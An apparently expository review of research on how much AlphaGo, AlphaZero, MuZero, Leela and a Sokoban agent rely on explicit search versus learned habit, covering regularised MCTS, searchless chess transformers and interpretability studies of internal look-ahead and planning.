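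One possible reason the better policy helps so much is that it saves computing time. One pass through the policy network rates every legal move, whereas the value network would need a separate pass for each of about 250 positions. With a fixed five seconds, a search without good priors wastes most of its time. AlphaGo's scaling results make it doubtful that a version without the policy network would catch up if it had, say, forty times the computing power. With 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs, the full program gained only 250 points. A weaker program might gain more from extra hardware, but 813 points is a lot to recover.

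Silver and colleagues also tried different policy networks inside AlphaGo. One was as fast as the standard network but received less information about the board, and it predicted 47.6 percent of expert moves instead of 55.4 percent. AlphaGo won only 15 percent of games with this network against the standard version, so the quality of the priors matters even when speed is equal. Another network was larger and averaged its outputs over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69 percent of games against the standard network without search. Inside AlphaGo, it won only 5 percent because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, which left time for far fewer simulations. A better policy network can therefore make the program play worse if it leaves too little time for search.

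Another reason is that the moves most worth examining are not always those with the highest estimated value. Suppose a certain kind of sacrifice fails nine times out of ten and wins outright the tenth time. Its average value is poor, but it is still worth searching because a few simulations may reveal whether it works in the current position. From AlphaGo Zero onwards, the policy network learns to predict how a search will distribute its visits, which is close to learning which moves are worth examining. This explanation fits the original AlphaGo less well, since its policy network learned only from human moves.

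The policy might also protect the search from mistakes in the value network. A program that considers every legal move will reach strange positions that the network overrates, and a policy that avoids strange moves keeps most of these positions out of the search tree. In that case, habit not only saves time but also changes which move the program would choose even with plenty of time to search. The AlphaGo tournament results don't distinguish this explanation from the others, but experiments on MuZero give it some support.

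### A compromise between value and habit

The tournament shows that the policy matters without saying how the search combines it with the values. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, derived a formula for this. DeepMind had designed AlphaZero's selection rule by hand, but they proved that its visit shares approximate the solution of a well-defined optimisation problem. The solution is the set of move probabilities y that maximises

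q·y − λ · KL(prior, y)

The first term, q·y, is the average value the agent would get by choosing moves with probabilities y, using the values the search has found. The second is a penalty for departing from the policy prior. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(prior, y) = Σ prior(a) · log(prior(a) / y(a))

It is zero when y equals the prior, and it grows without limit as y takes all the probability away from a move that the prior considers possible. The weight λ depends on the number of simulations N and the number of legal moves k:

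λ = c · √N / (k + N)

Here c is the exploration constant from the selection rule. Once there are more simulations than legal moves, λ falls, eventually in proportion to 1/√N.

With a very large λ, the best y is the prior itself, and the agent simply imitates its policy network. With λ at zero, the best y puts everything on the move with the highest value, which is the argmax. A real search lies somewhere between the two and moves towards the argmax as it runs. The exact solution is

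y(a) = λ · prior(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. It is always higher than the best move's value, so a move gets a large share if the prior likes it or if its value is close to α. The search never calculates this solution. But at each step, as Grill and colleagues show, the selection rule adds a visit to the move that would increase the quantity being maximised the fastest, so the visit shares keep moving towards it.

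The three-move example from the first section shows how close they get. Moves A, B and C had priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70, and c was 1.

| Simulations | λ | Shares from the formula (A, B, C) | Actual visit shares (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 59%, 37%, 3% | 60%, 40%, 0% |
| 50 | 0.13 | 35%, 22%, 43% | 50%, 36%, 14% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 27%, 17%, 56% | 27%, 18%, 55% |
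| 1,000 | 0.03 | 9%, 6%, 85% | 9%, 6%, 85% |

The first row uses the information the search had after ten simulations, when it had not yet tried C and still counted C's value as zero. The second row is the only poor match, because the search first tried C on the 44th simulation. That changed the solution at once, but six more simulations were too few for the visits to match it.

On this analysis the sceptic is partly right, because the quantity AlphaZero maximises at the root of its tree includes a term for staying close to its learned habits (the prior). The weight on that term, λ, varies widely. With c = 1, it is about 0.10 for MuZero on an Atari game with 18 actions and 50 simulations, and about 0.03 for AlphaZero in chess training, with 800 simulations and about 30 legal moves. After a minute of searching in a chess match it is about 0.0005, so the prior hardly affects the choice between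 moves of clearly different value. However, positions deeper in the tree receive fewer simulations, so the prior still strongly influences the lines of play that produce those values.

Only part of this pull comes from habit. Grill and colleagues prove a similar result for UCT, which has no learned policy, so its penalty pulls the visits towards equal shares for all moves. Exploration requires some such term. The learned prior makes the pull favour particular moves, which creates a problem for the goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues. Swapping the two arguments of KL changes the solution to prior(a) · exp(q(a)/λ), rescaled to sum to one, which is their soft maximiser weighted by the prior. An observer who fitted the soft maximiser without the prior would treat AlphaZero's departures from the best move as random noise, although many of them favour moves to which the policy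 network gives high probability.

Grill and colleagues also built a version of MuZero that used the exact solution instead of the visit shares, both to choose moves and to train the network. On Ms. Pac-Man with five simulations per move, it learned faster than ordinary MuZero and reached much higher scores. From about 24 simulations, the two performed similarly. Most of the gain at five simulations came from training on the exact solution. Both versions did equally little search, so some of the apparent reliance on habit comes from recording the search results as a handful of whole visits, which discards much of the information about values. In later work that He and colleagues mention, an improved planner played Go well with only two or four simulations per move.

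### Search during play and search during training

A simple way to measure what search contributes is to switch it off. Silver and colleagues did this with the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for longest, through 29 million games over 40 days. With search and five seconds per move, it had a rating of 5,185. The network alone, always playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil, while searching on 176 graphics processors, was rated 3,144. The network without search was therefore about as strong as a program that could beat a professional, but the gap of 2,130 points implies that it would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full program.

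These figures don't measure how many of the moves come from search. If the network alone chose the same move as the full program nine times out of ten, it would still choose differently about ten times in a game of a hundred moves per player, and one of those moves could lose the game. Search could therefore decide the result even if habit accounted for most of the moves.

Switching off search in the finished program also doesn't remove the effect search had on training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of search during training and testing in MuZero. They trained it on eight tasks: three Pac-Man and Atari-style games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board and three simulated control problems. A full search could supply the targets from which the policy learned, choose moves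 during training, choose moves in the final test, or do any combination of these. Versions that didn't use a full search for the targets looked one step ahead instead. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

| Search supplies policy targets | Search chooses training moves | Search chooses test moves | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7 |
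| No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

The fourth version reached 90 percent of full performance using only its policy network during the test. Searching during the test made a small difference on most tasks and a large one on only two, 9-by-9 Go and Acrobot (swinging a jointed pendulum upright). During training, searching two steps ahead was enough to produce a reasonably good policy, even in Go and Sokoban.

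More search was not always better either. With 625 simulations per move, the median agent did slightly worse than with its usual number, possibly because small errors in the learned world model add up over long imagined sequences. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised the median score by only about two points, although Ms. Pac-Man scores more than doubled. The simulator contained information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible, so even that gain may overstate the benefit of a more accurate model.

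The strongest evidence against the simple maximising picture comes from a test in which Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which examines moves in order and ignores the policy prior. Performance fell sharply, even with the perfect simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and take the one with the highest value. This is the one-line rule from the first section, and it did much worse than following the policy. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function is unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes, because training seldom included their results. An agent that always chose the action it valued most would therefore play these games badly, and MuZero plays them well partly because its policy prior stops it from choosing that way.

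He et al. tested how much search in MuZero's learned world model depends on the policy prior. They removed the value network, evaluated positions with random playouts inside the model, and compared a search guided by the learned prior with one that gave every action the same prior. With equal priors, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander, a landing simulation, and in the Atari game Breakout. It had some success in Cart Pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, but much less than a search with the real simulator. With the learned prior and enough simulations, search did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

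Random playouts are a cruder way to evaluate positions than MuZero's value network, so this experiment understates what MuZero can do. In the same study, complete MuZero agents did substantially better throughout training than their policy networks alone, which seems to conflict with the small benefit from search that Hamrick et al. measured. He et al. suggest that the policies in Hamrick et al.'s study may already have been close to the best possible, leaving little for search to improve.

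In a later paper, *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues examined in more detail where the learned model fails. They added a decoder that turns MuZero's internal states back into pictures of the game, and studied two board games, 9-by-9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games. The decoded pictures became less accurate the further ahead MuZero imagined. In one Gomoku search, the pictures of positions beyond the end of the game were a blur, although the value estimates there stayed consistent. Averaging values over several imagined steps kept the errors small or at least limited, which helps to explain why the search works with a faulty model. More search kept improving performance in the board games, where the model was more accurate, but in the Atari games extra simulations helped only up to a point and could then lower the score.

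The balance between search and habit depends heavily on the task. In many Atari games, search makes only modest corrections to a trained MuZero's learned policy, but in Go the program plays far worse without search.

### Chess without search

Habit can also be good enough to make search look unnecessary. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million chess games that people had played online. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the estimates directly from the position and the move. Without searching, the largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games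 against people.

Memorisation can't explain this, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that no training game contained. Against other programs, however, the same network's rating was only 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network can learn a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish's search but that a perfect copy is still out of reach. They also tested AlphaZero and Leela with and without search in the same tournament:

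| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

In both programs, the value network alone beat the policy network alone, so choosing the move with the highest learned value worked better than learned habit. Hamrick and colleagues saw the reverse in Sokoban. Part of the advantage probably comes from the value network evaluating around 30 positions per move, while the policy network evaluates one. Still, the result means that maximising a learned value can work. Whether it does depends on how reliable the value function is for unusual moves, and in chess it seems reliable enough.

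An agent can choose by maximising value and still rely entirely on what it learned in training. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer does both. It picks the move with the highest learned value, with no policy prior, exploration bonus or visit count, so it follows the rule "pick what you value most" more literally than AlphaZero does. It doesn't look ahead, unless it does so inside its layers, a possibility the next section discusses.

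Others have since tried to make searchless programs stronger. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) contrasts its aim of maximum playing strength with Ruoss and colleagues' aim of distilling a search. Its network recognised a fortress, a defensive set-up that a stronger opponent can't break, and found a long king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short once played. Leela's developers adopted this kind of network, known as Chessformer, and trained its policy on visit counts from tree searches.

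In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue that learning to imitate a search differs somewhat from learning to play without one. Visit counts record where a search spent its time, so they are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search. The training games also came from a player that did search, so they contain few of the awkward positions that a searchless player gets into. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained the Chessformer network, which had a searchless rating of 2374, by having it play against itself without search for about 2,000 training steps.

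The improvement was small. The best version gained about 17 points, give or take 8, and won 361 games, drew 318 and lost 321 against the original network. Because it was the best result from several training methods, some of that margin may be luck. Longer training might help more, but on this evidence the policy that had learned from search was already hard to improve by training without search.

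Their results on forced checkmates show that such a policy does worse as the mates get longer. The original network solved 99.9 percent of mates in one, 98.8 percent of mates in two, 92.6 percent of mates in three, 77.2 percent of mates in four and 58.0 percent of mates in five. Longer mates need more correct moves in a row, and their first moves also seem harder for the network to find. A player who finds the first move of a mate in five then faces a mate in four, so the fall from 77 to 58 percent suggests that the network finds that first move about 75 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the first move of a mate in two. A search with enough time would find all of these mates.

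In 71 percent of the puzzles the network failed, its second choice was the correct move. Even a short search comparing its top two moves might therefore correct many of its mistakes. Training on puzzles is a poor substitute for this search. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one version on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its rating fell by about 260 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original.

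### Whether habit is stored search

A defender of the word "maximiser" can reply that, from AlphaGo Zero onwards, the learned habits also come from maximising. The policy network learns from search results, so following it amounts to reusing earlier searches.

Grill and colleagues' formula shows how this could work over several rounds of training. In the three-move example, suppose each round runs 100 simulations, the values stay the same, and the network learns the resulting shares perfectly. The formula raises C's share from 10 percent to 56 percent after one round, 82 percent after two and 93 percent after three. Each search is a compromise with habit, but the habit shifts towards the highest-value move every round, so the compromise gives up less value each time. In this idealised case, the policy ends up close to the argmax even though no single search moves it that far.

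Hamrick and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that something like this happens in practice. Agents that acted from the policy alone scored 46.7 when trained without full search and 90.3 when trained with it, so nearly half of the final performance came from habit that search had helped to create. The source of the habit also mattered in AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but within a day of training the self-taught program was beating the program that used it.

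The reply doesn't work for the original AlphaGo, whose policy network learned from human players. Some of those players had no doubt thought several moves ahead, but AlphaGo's own search and value function didn't help form the habits it learned from them. The tournament also showed the largest contribution from the policy in this program. Its strength came from combining a search for winning positions with habits learned from human play.

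Even in the later programs, the network retains only part of what search finds. Two measures of the shortfall are the 2,130 Elo points AlphaGo Zero loses without search and Chessformer's declining success as mates get longer. The network also retains conclusions from searches that used earlier value estimates, including any mistakes those estimates caused.

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search helps where stored results don't apply by training MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and then giving it new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, particularly for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores still levelled off far below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved. The search still used the old policy to select moves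 and the old value function to evaluate the results, and neither generalised well enough to the new mazes.

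## Whether learned policies search internally

A policy network that chooses its move in a single pass, with no search program attached, may still be planning rather than acting from habit. A network with many layers calculates in many steps, and training could have taught it to use some of them to work out what would follow from a move, even though nobody designed it to. Such a network would keep planning after an engineer switched off its tree search. Researchers have looked for this internal planning mainly in the chess program Leela and in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

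### Look-ahead, comparison and search

A network looks ahead if it represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. It compares alternatives if it represents more than one course of action and chooses between them. It searches by an explicit score if it also rates each course of action with an internal measure of how good the result would be. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires the explicit score, so evidence that a network looks ahead isn't enough to show that it is an optimizer.

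Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) claim only that Leela looks ahead in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In a blog post of the same title, Jenner explains why they don't claim that it searches. He describes a hypothetical network that follows one promising line of play and, if the line turns out badly, falls back on a safe-looking move without checking where that leads. Such a network would look ahead but arguably wouldn't search. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but the team had only anecdotal evidence for this.

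The evidence comes from a network's activations, the numbers it calculates between its input and its output. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to read some fact from the activations, such as where a piece will land two moves later. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the network on one position, replace a few activations with those from a slightly different position, and measure how much the output changes. In ablation, they set part of the network to zero instead. With a fourth method, the logit lens, they skip the later layers and read off the move the network would play if its calculation stopped early.

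### Future moves in Leela

Leela's network handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles words, so Jenner and colleagues could ask what it stored about a given square at each of its 15 layers. They studied the network without tree search. The network had learned from the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests the chess network Leela on positions chosen to be hard to solve by recognising a familiar pattern. From 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess, it keeps about 22,500, each with a single winning line. A much smaller network gave each of the player's moves in that line a probability of 10 percent or less, whereas Leela gave each at least 50 percent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, since otherwise nobody could predict the move after it.

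In one of these puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, what it stores about h4 should affect whether it sacrifices the knight, although no piece will reach h4 until two moves later.

To test this by patching, they made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly changed the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing the activations of one square at a time with those from the spoiled version. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle,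 excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, cut the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 percent to about 37 percent.

They also found a route by which the information travels. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between positions, which in Leela are squares. One head in layer 12 often moved information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, where Leela needs it to score the first move. Setting the strength of this one connection to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, although Leela has about 1.5 million such connections for each board position. Setting the same head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect.

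Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the rook's landing square, and they did the same for knights and bishops. In puzzles whose solutions continued past the third move, this cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use these heads to compute what a piece would do after it lands.

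Finally, a probe given the landing square of the first move correctly predicted the landing square of the third in 92 percent of puzzles. The same kind of probe was correct in 15 percent of puzzles on a network with random weights.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead, but only in puzzles like the selected ones, which all have one clear continuation and which Leela always solves. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent before selection, and the effects were mostly weaker in the other 17 percent. The results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. The experiments also follow only the best line, so they can't show whether Leela compares it with another.

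### Look-ahead or a long pattern

A commenter under Jenner's post doubted that Leela looks ahead at all, and suggested that it had learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. For example, a knight move to g6 is often good if the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook is ready to move to the h-file. A network that had learned this pattern would have to store something about where the rook could go, and probing and patching would presumably detect it. Unfamiliar positions would help distinguish pattern recognition from look-ahead, because a procedure that plays out moves and assesses the results works on almost any board, whereas a network has to learn each pattern from many examples.

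The commenter then tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from real games. After removing problems with invented rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move, 1,895 of about 194,000 remained. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. A player who solves these problems by calculating should do worse on longer mates, and should be confident of winning after finding one. Leela did better on longer mates. When it chose the right move, its estimated chance of winning was around 40 percent however long the mate was, compared with around 30 percent when it chose wrongly. If White was far enough behind in material, the estimate was nearly zero even when Leela had chosen the winning move.

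Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often picked the right first move by luck, because it looked natural. To avoid such cases, his team had discarded puzzles that a weak network could solve. The reply seems fair, since a network that picks the right move by luck need not estimate a high chance of winning. The result on longer mates may also reflect the problems more than it reflects Leela. Composers like surprising first moves, and a short mate has fewer later moves where they could put the surprise instead. On the checkmate puzzles Miłosz and colleagues used, a network of the type Leela's developers later adopted did do worse on longer mates. In Jenner and colleagues' own puzzles, patching the landing square of the third move also lowered Leela's estimate of its chance of winning, so its evaluation of those positions does depend on the future move.

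Still, the test is decent evidence that calculation doesn't explain most of Leela's success on unfamiliar problems. Jenner finds it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. He places the network between a lookup table and a brute-force search, far from both.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer sequences of moves. Probes could find the landing squares of the third, fifth and seventh moves, but less accurately for later moves. For the seventh, which is the player's own fourth move, accuracy was low but higher than on a random network. Cruz thinks this is near the limit of how far Leela looks ahead.

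Cruz also found signs that Leela uses the same mechanism to look different numbers of moves ahead. The head in layer 12 responded most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. It seemed to respond in the same way whether this happened on moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This would not obviously happen if the network had learned each pattern separately. But a different head was more important in longer puzzles without a checkmate, and in some types of puzzle the fifth move hardly mattered. Cruz says the results can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

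The number of layers a network uses doesn't settle whether it searches internally either. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 made deeper attention layers matter more for every kind of move measured. If the deeper layers were used to look further ahead, the shift should be larger for longer mates, but it didn't differ clearly between mates in one, two and three.

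### Whether Leela compares several lines

To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, to which Leela gave probabilities of around one half each. Patching activations at the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. So what Leela stores about a future move in one line can affect whether it chooses the other line.

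This goes further than Jenner and colleagues' result because two lines are competing. But move probabilities must add up to one, so weakening one of two leading moves strengthens the other. Leela could therefore evaluate each line separately and compare them only in the final step. Cruz found that the layer-12 head seemed to carry information within each line separately.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar picture by another method in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained simpler replacements for the layers of a newer, stronger Leela network. In these replacements, only a few features are active at a time, and many have a clear meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". They traced a pathway of features behind every candidate move by suppressing each feature and measuring which moves became more or less likely.

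In one position examined by Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture and 26.1 percent for another queen capture. The pathway for the checkmate included information about White's bishop on d3, which the mate depends on, and about squares that Black's rook on f7 defends. Lin and colleagues traced the move's low probability to features that gave too much weight to defensive considerations around a pawn on g2.

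They conclude that the pathways for different moves run largely in parallel. Leela's design encourages this because it scores each move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Scoring candidates in parallel is a kind of comparison, but a policy that never looked past the current board would do the same. The example is also a mate in one, so it can't show that the network compares lines of several moves. Cruz's experiment is therefore better evidence that future moves affect the comparison. Neither study identifies a score that Leela uses to rate whole lines.

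Jenner doubts that Leela contains a general search algorithm. He thinks any search inside it would probably be specific to chess and full of rules of thumb, and might never represent the objective of winning. He also thinks Leela is quite unlikely to contain a search that someone could redirect by giving it a new goal.

### Correct moves that the network finds and drops

A network that looks ahead may still not act on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to read off a move at every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. In a tournament between the layers, playing strength rose slowly through the middle of the network and then steeply at the end:

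| Move read after layer | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (final) | 2,268 |

In some puzzles, however, an earlier layer ranks the right move first but the final layer ranks another move above it. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved, so forgetting is fairly common in hard tactical positions. They kept only puzzles in which the network would find the rest of the winning line once given the first move.

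In 87.3 percent of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and the right move is usually a check, a capture or both. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent of forgotten puzzles. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

A failure of look-ahead doesn't seem to be the cause. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier tests and got similar results. Patching the landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. In 61.6 percent of the puzzles, cutting the single connection in layer 12 had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections. A probe found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, the network gave the right move a probability of 5.8 percent, and cutting that connection lowered it to 1.0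 percent, so most of the move's remaining probability came from look-ahead.

In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the network still has the solution after its last attention step, so the final feed-forward layer, the only processing left, must override it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure this, they calculated how each layer's favoured moves would change old handwritten scoring terms from Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. The early and middle layers favoured attack, while the later ones gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

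They then tested whether this preference caused the override. At layer 13, just before the override, they shifted the activations in the direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering solved 519 that the network had failed and made it fail 129 that it had solved. It recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles in this set, but it also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Those figures imply that nearly half of the 519 came from the second group, so the steering must do more than uncover answers that the network has already found. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so making the network more aggressive would help with many of them anyway. The experiment is good evidence that caution keeps the network from playing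 these moves, but weaker evidence that each move comes from a finished calculation.

The training objective doesn't require this caution. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search Leela uses to produce its training targets, and on average the search gave the right move 93.1 percent of its visits. They think positions like these probably never came up in training, and that the network was applying a preference that works well in normal games. The preference also affects the complete program. Leela's tree search solves the forgotten puzzles with enough simulations, but it needs more of them with a prior from the final layer than with one from the layer before. On puzzles the network already solves, the final layer's prior makes the search more efficient.

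### Predicting a policy from its own values

Leela's network outputs a value estimate as well as a policy. For each forgotten puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues compared the network's value estimate for the position after the right move with its estimate for the position after the move it chose. The estimate was higher after the right move in 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles.

Predicting that the network plays its highest-valued move would be wrong for at least 97 percent of these choices. The one-step planner from the first section, using the same network's values, would therefore almost never have played the same moves as the policy.

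This figure applies only to puzzles that the policy got wrong, and the two outputs presumably agree far more often in ordinary positions. The value output also has an easier task, because it receives the board after the move, while the policy has to choose from the board before it. Calculating each move's rating would take another pass through the network, so the policy chooses without comparing the two ratings.

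Even so, the result is a problem for predicting a trained policy's behaviour from its value function. The policy and value outputs share nearly all of the network and learn from the same games, yet here they disagree, and the policy is usually the more cautious. This bias is too consistent to be explained by the random mistakes that MacDermott and colleagues' measure allows for. An observer who saw only the quiet moves might conclude that the network prioritises safety over winning, although its value estimates are higher for the sacrifice.

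Finding the look-ahead doesn't solve the problem. A researcher who had found representations of future moves in the network, and shown by patching that they affected its output, would probably have predicted the sacrifice too.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Leela's network learned by imitating searches, so it is perhaps unsurprising that it picked up some look-ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned Sokoban from reward alone, with no searches to imitate, no world model and no search program. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

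The agent's network runs the same three layers three times before each action and carries its activations over to the next step. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents solve more levels when given extra time before moving, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

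Bush and colleagues trained probes on the agent's activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the agent began with an obvious route, which turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. This looks like evaluation, but the evidence for it is a set of selected examples.

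When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate predictions of what it went on to do. At about the point in training when its plans became readable, the agent also began to solve more levels when given extra time.

Their strongest evidence comes from altering the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. Then they edited the activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to give the first square of the long route the correct direction. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a check, they made edits of the same size using probes with random weights. The table gives the success rates in percent.

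| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits specified only the start of the long route, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the network filled in the rest of the plan. That is hard to explain if the activations merely reflect a decision the network makes elsewhere. The agent clearly looks ahead. Its changes of route suggest it also compares alternatives, but the probes don't show how it decides between them.

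### How the Sokoban plans grow

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network stores its activations in 96 channels, each a map of the grid. Of these, 59 contain parts of the plan. For instance, a high number on a square in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37.

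A plan starts as high activations next to the boxes and targets. The network's weights then copy each activation to the next square in the direction of travel, so the route grows forwards from a box and backwards from a target until the two ends meet. Weaker weights handle turns, so a route tends to run straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative activations, and the same weights spread these back along the route, erasing the last few squares so that another route can grow. When Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by forcing the activations at a wall to be positive, the network's plan went straight through the wall.

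If two routes are possible for one box, the channels for the different directions suppress one another on each square, and only the strongest stays active. Cutting the connections between these channels left both routes active. This is clearer evidence of comparison than anyone has found in Leela, because both the alternatives and the mechanism that selects between them are visible.

Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts of a textbook search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of which state each action leads to, a rule for choosing what to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan. The Sokoban network has something like each of these, but it doesn't separate them as AlphaZero does. The weights that extend a route also encode where a push will move a box, which is part of a world model. The activations that represent a route also serve as its rating, because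 the network selects routes with stronger activations over the alternatives.

That rating differs from the reward in training, which subtracted 0.1 for every step and therefore favoured short solutions. The activations don't represent a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because each route grows only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one is complete first. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. If both lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one. If the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Someone watching ordinary play could predict the agent's choice nearly every time by assuming that it prefers short routes, but wouldn't have found what determines the choice.

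Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the reward. It fits that term better than the other networks in this section. Whether it searches by an explicit score depends on how strictly one defines a score. The activations record whether a route is blocked and how strongly the network favours it, but they don't estimate how good the result would be. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network's separate value output probably works by counting the active squares in the plan. Unlike AlphaZero, which uses value estimates to shape its plan, this network seems to form the plan first and derive the value estimate from it.

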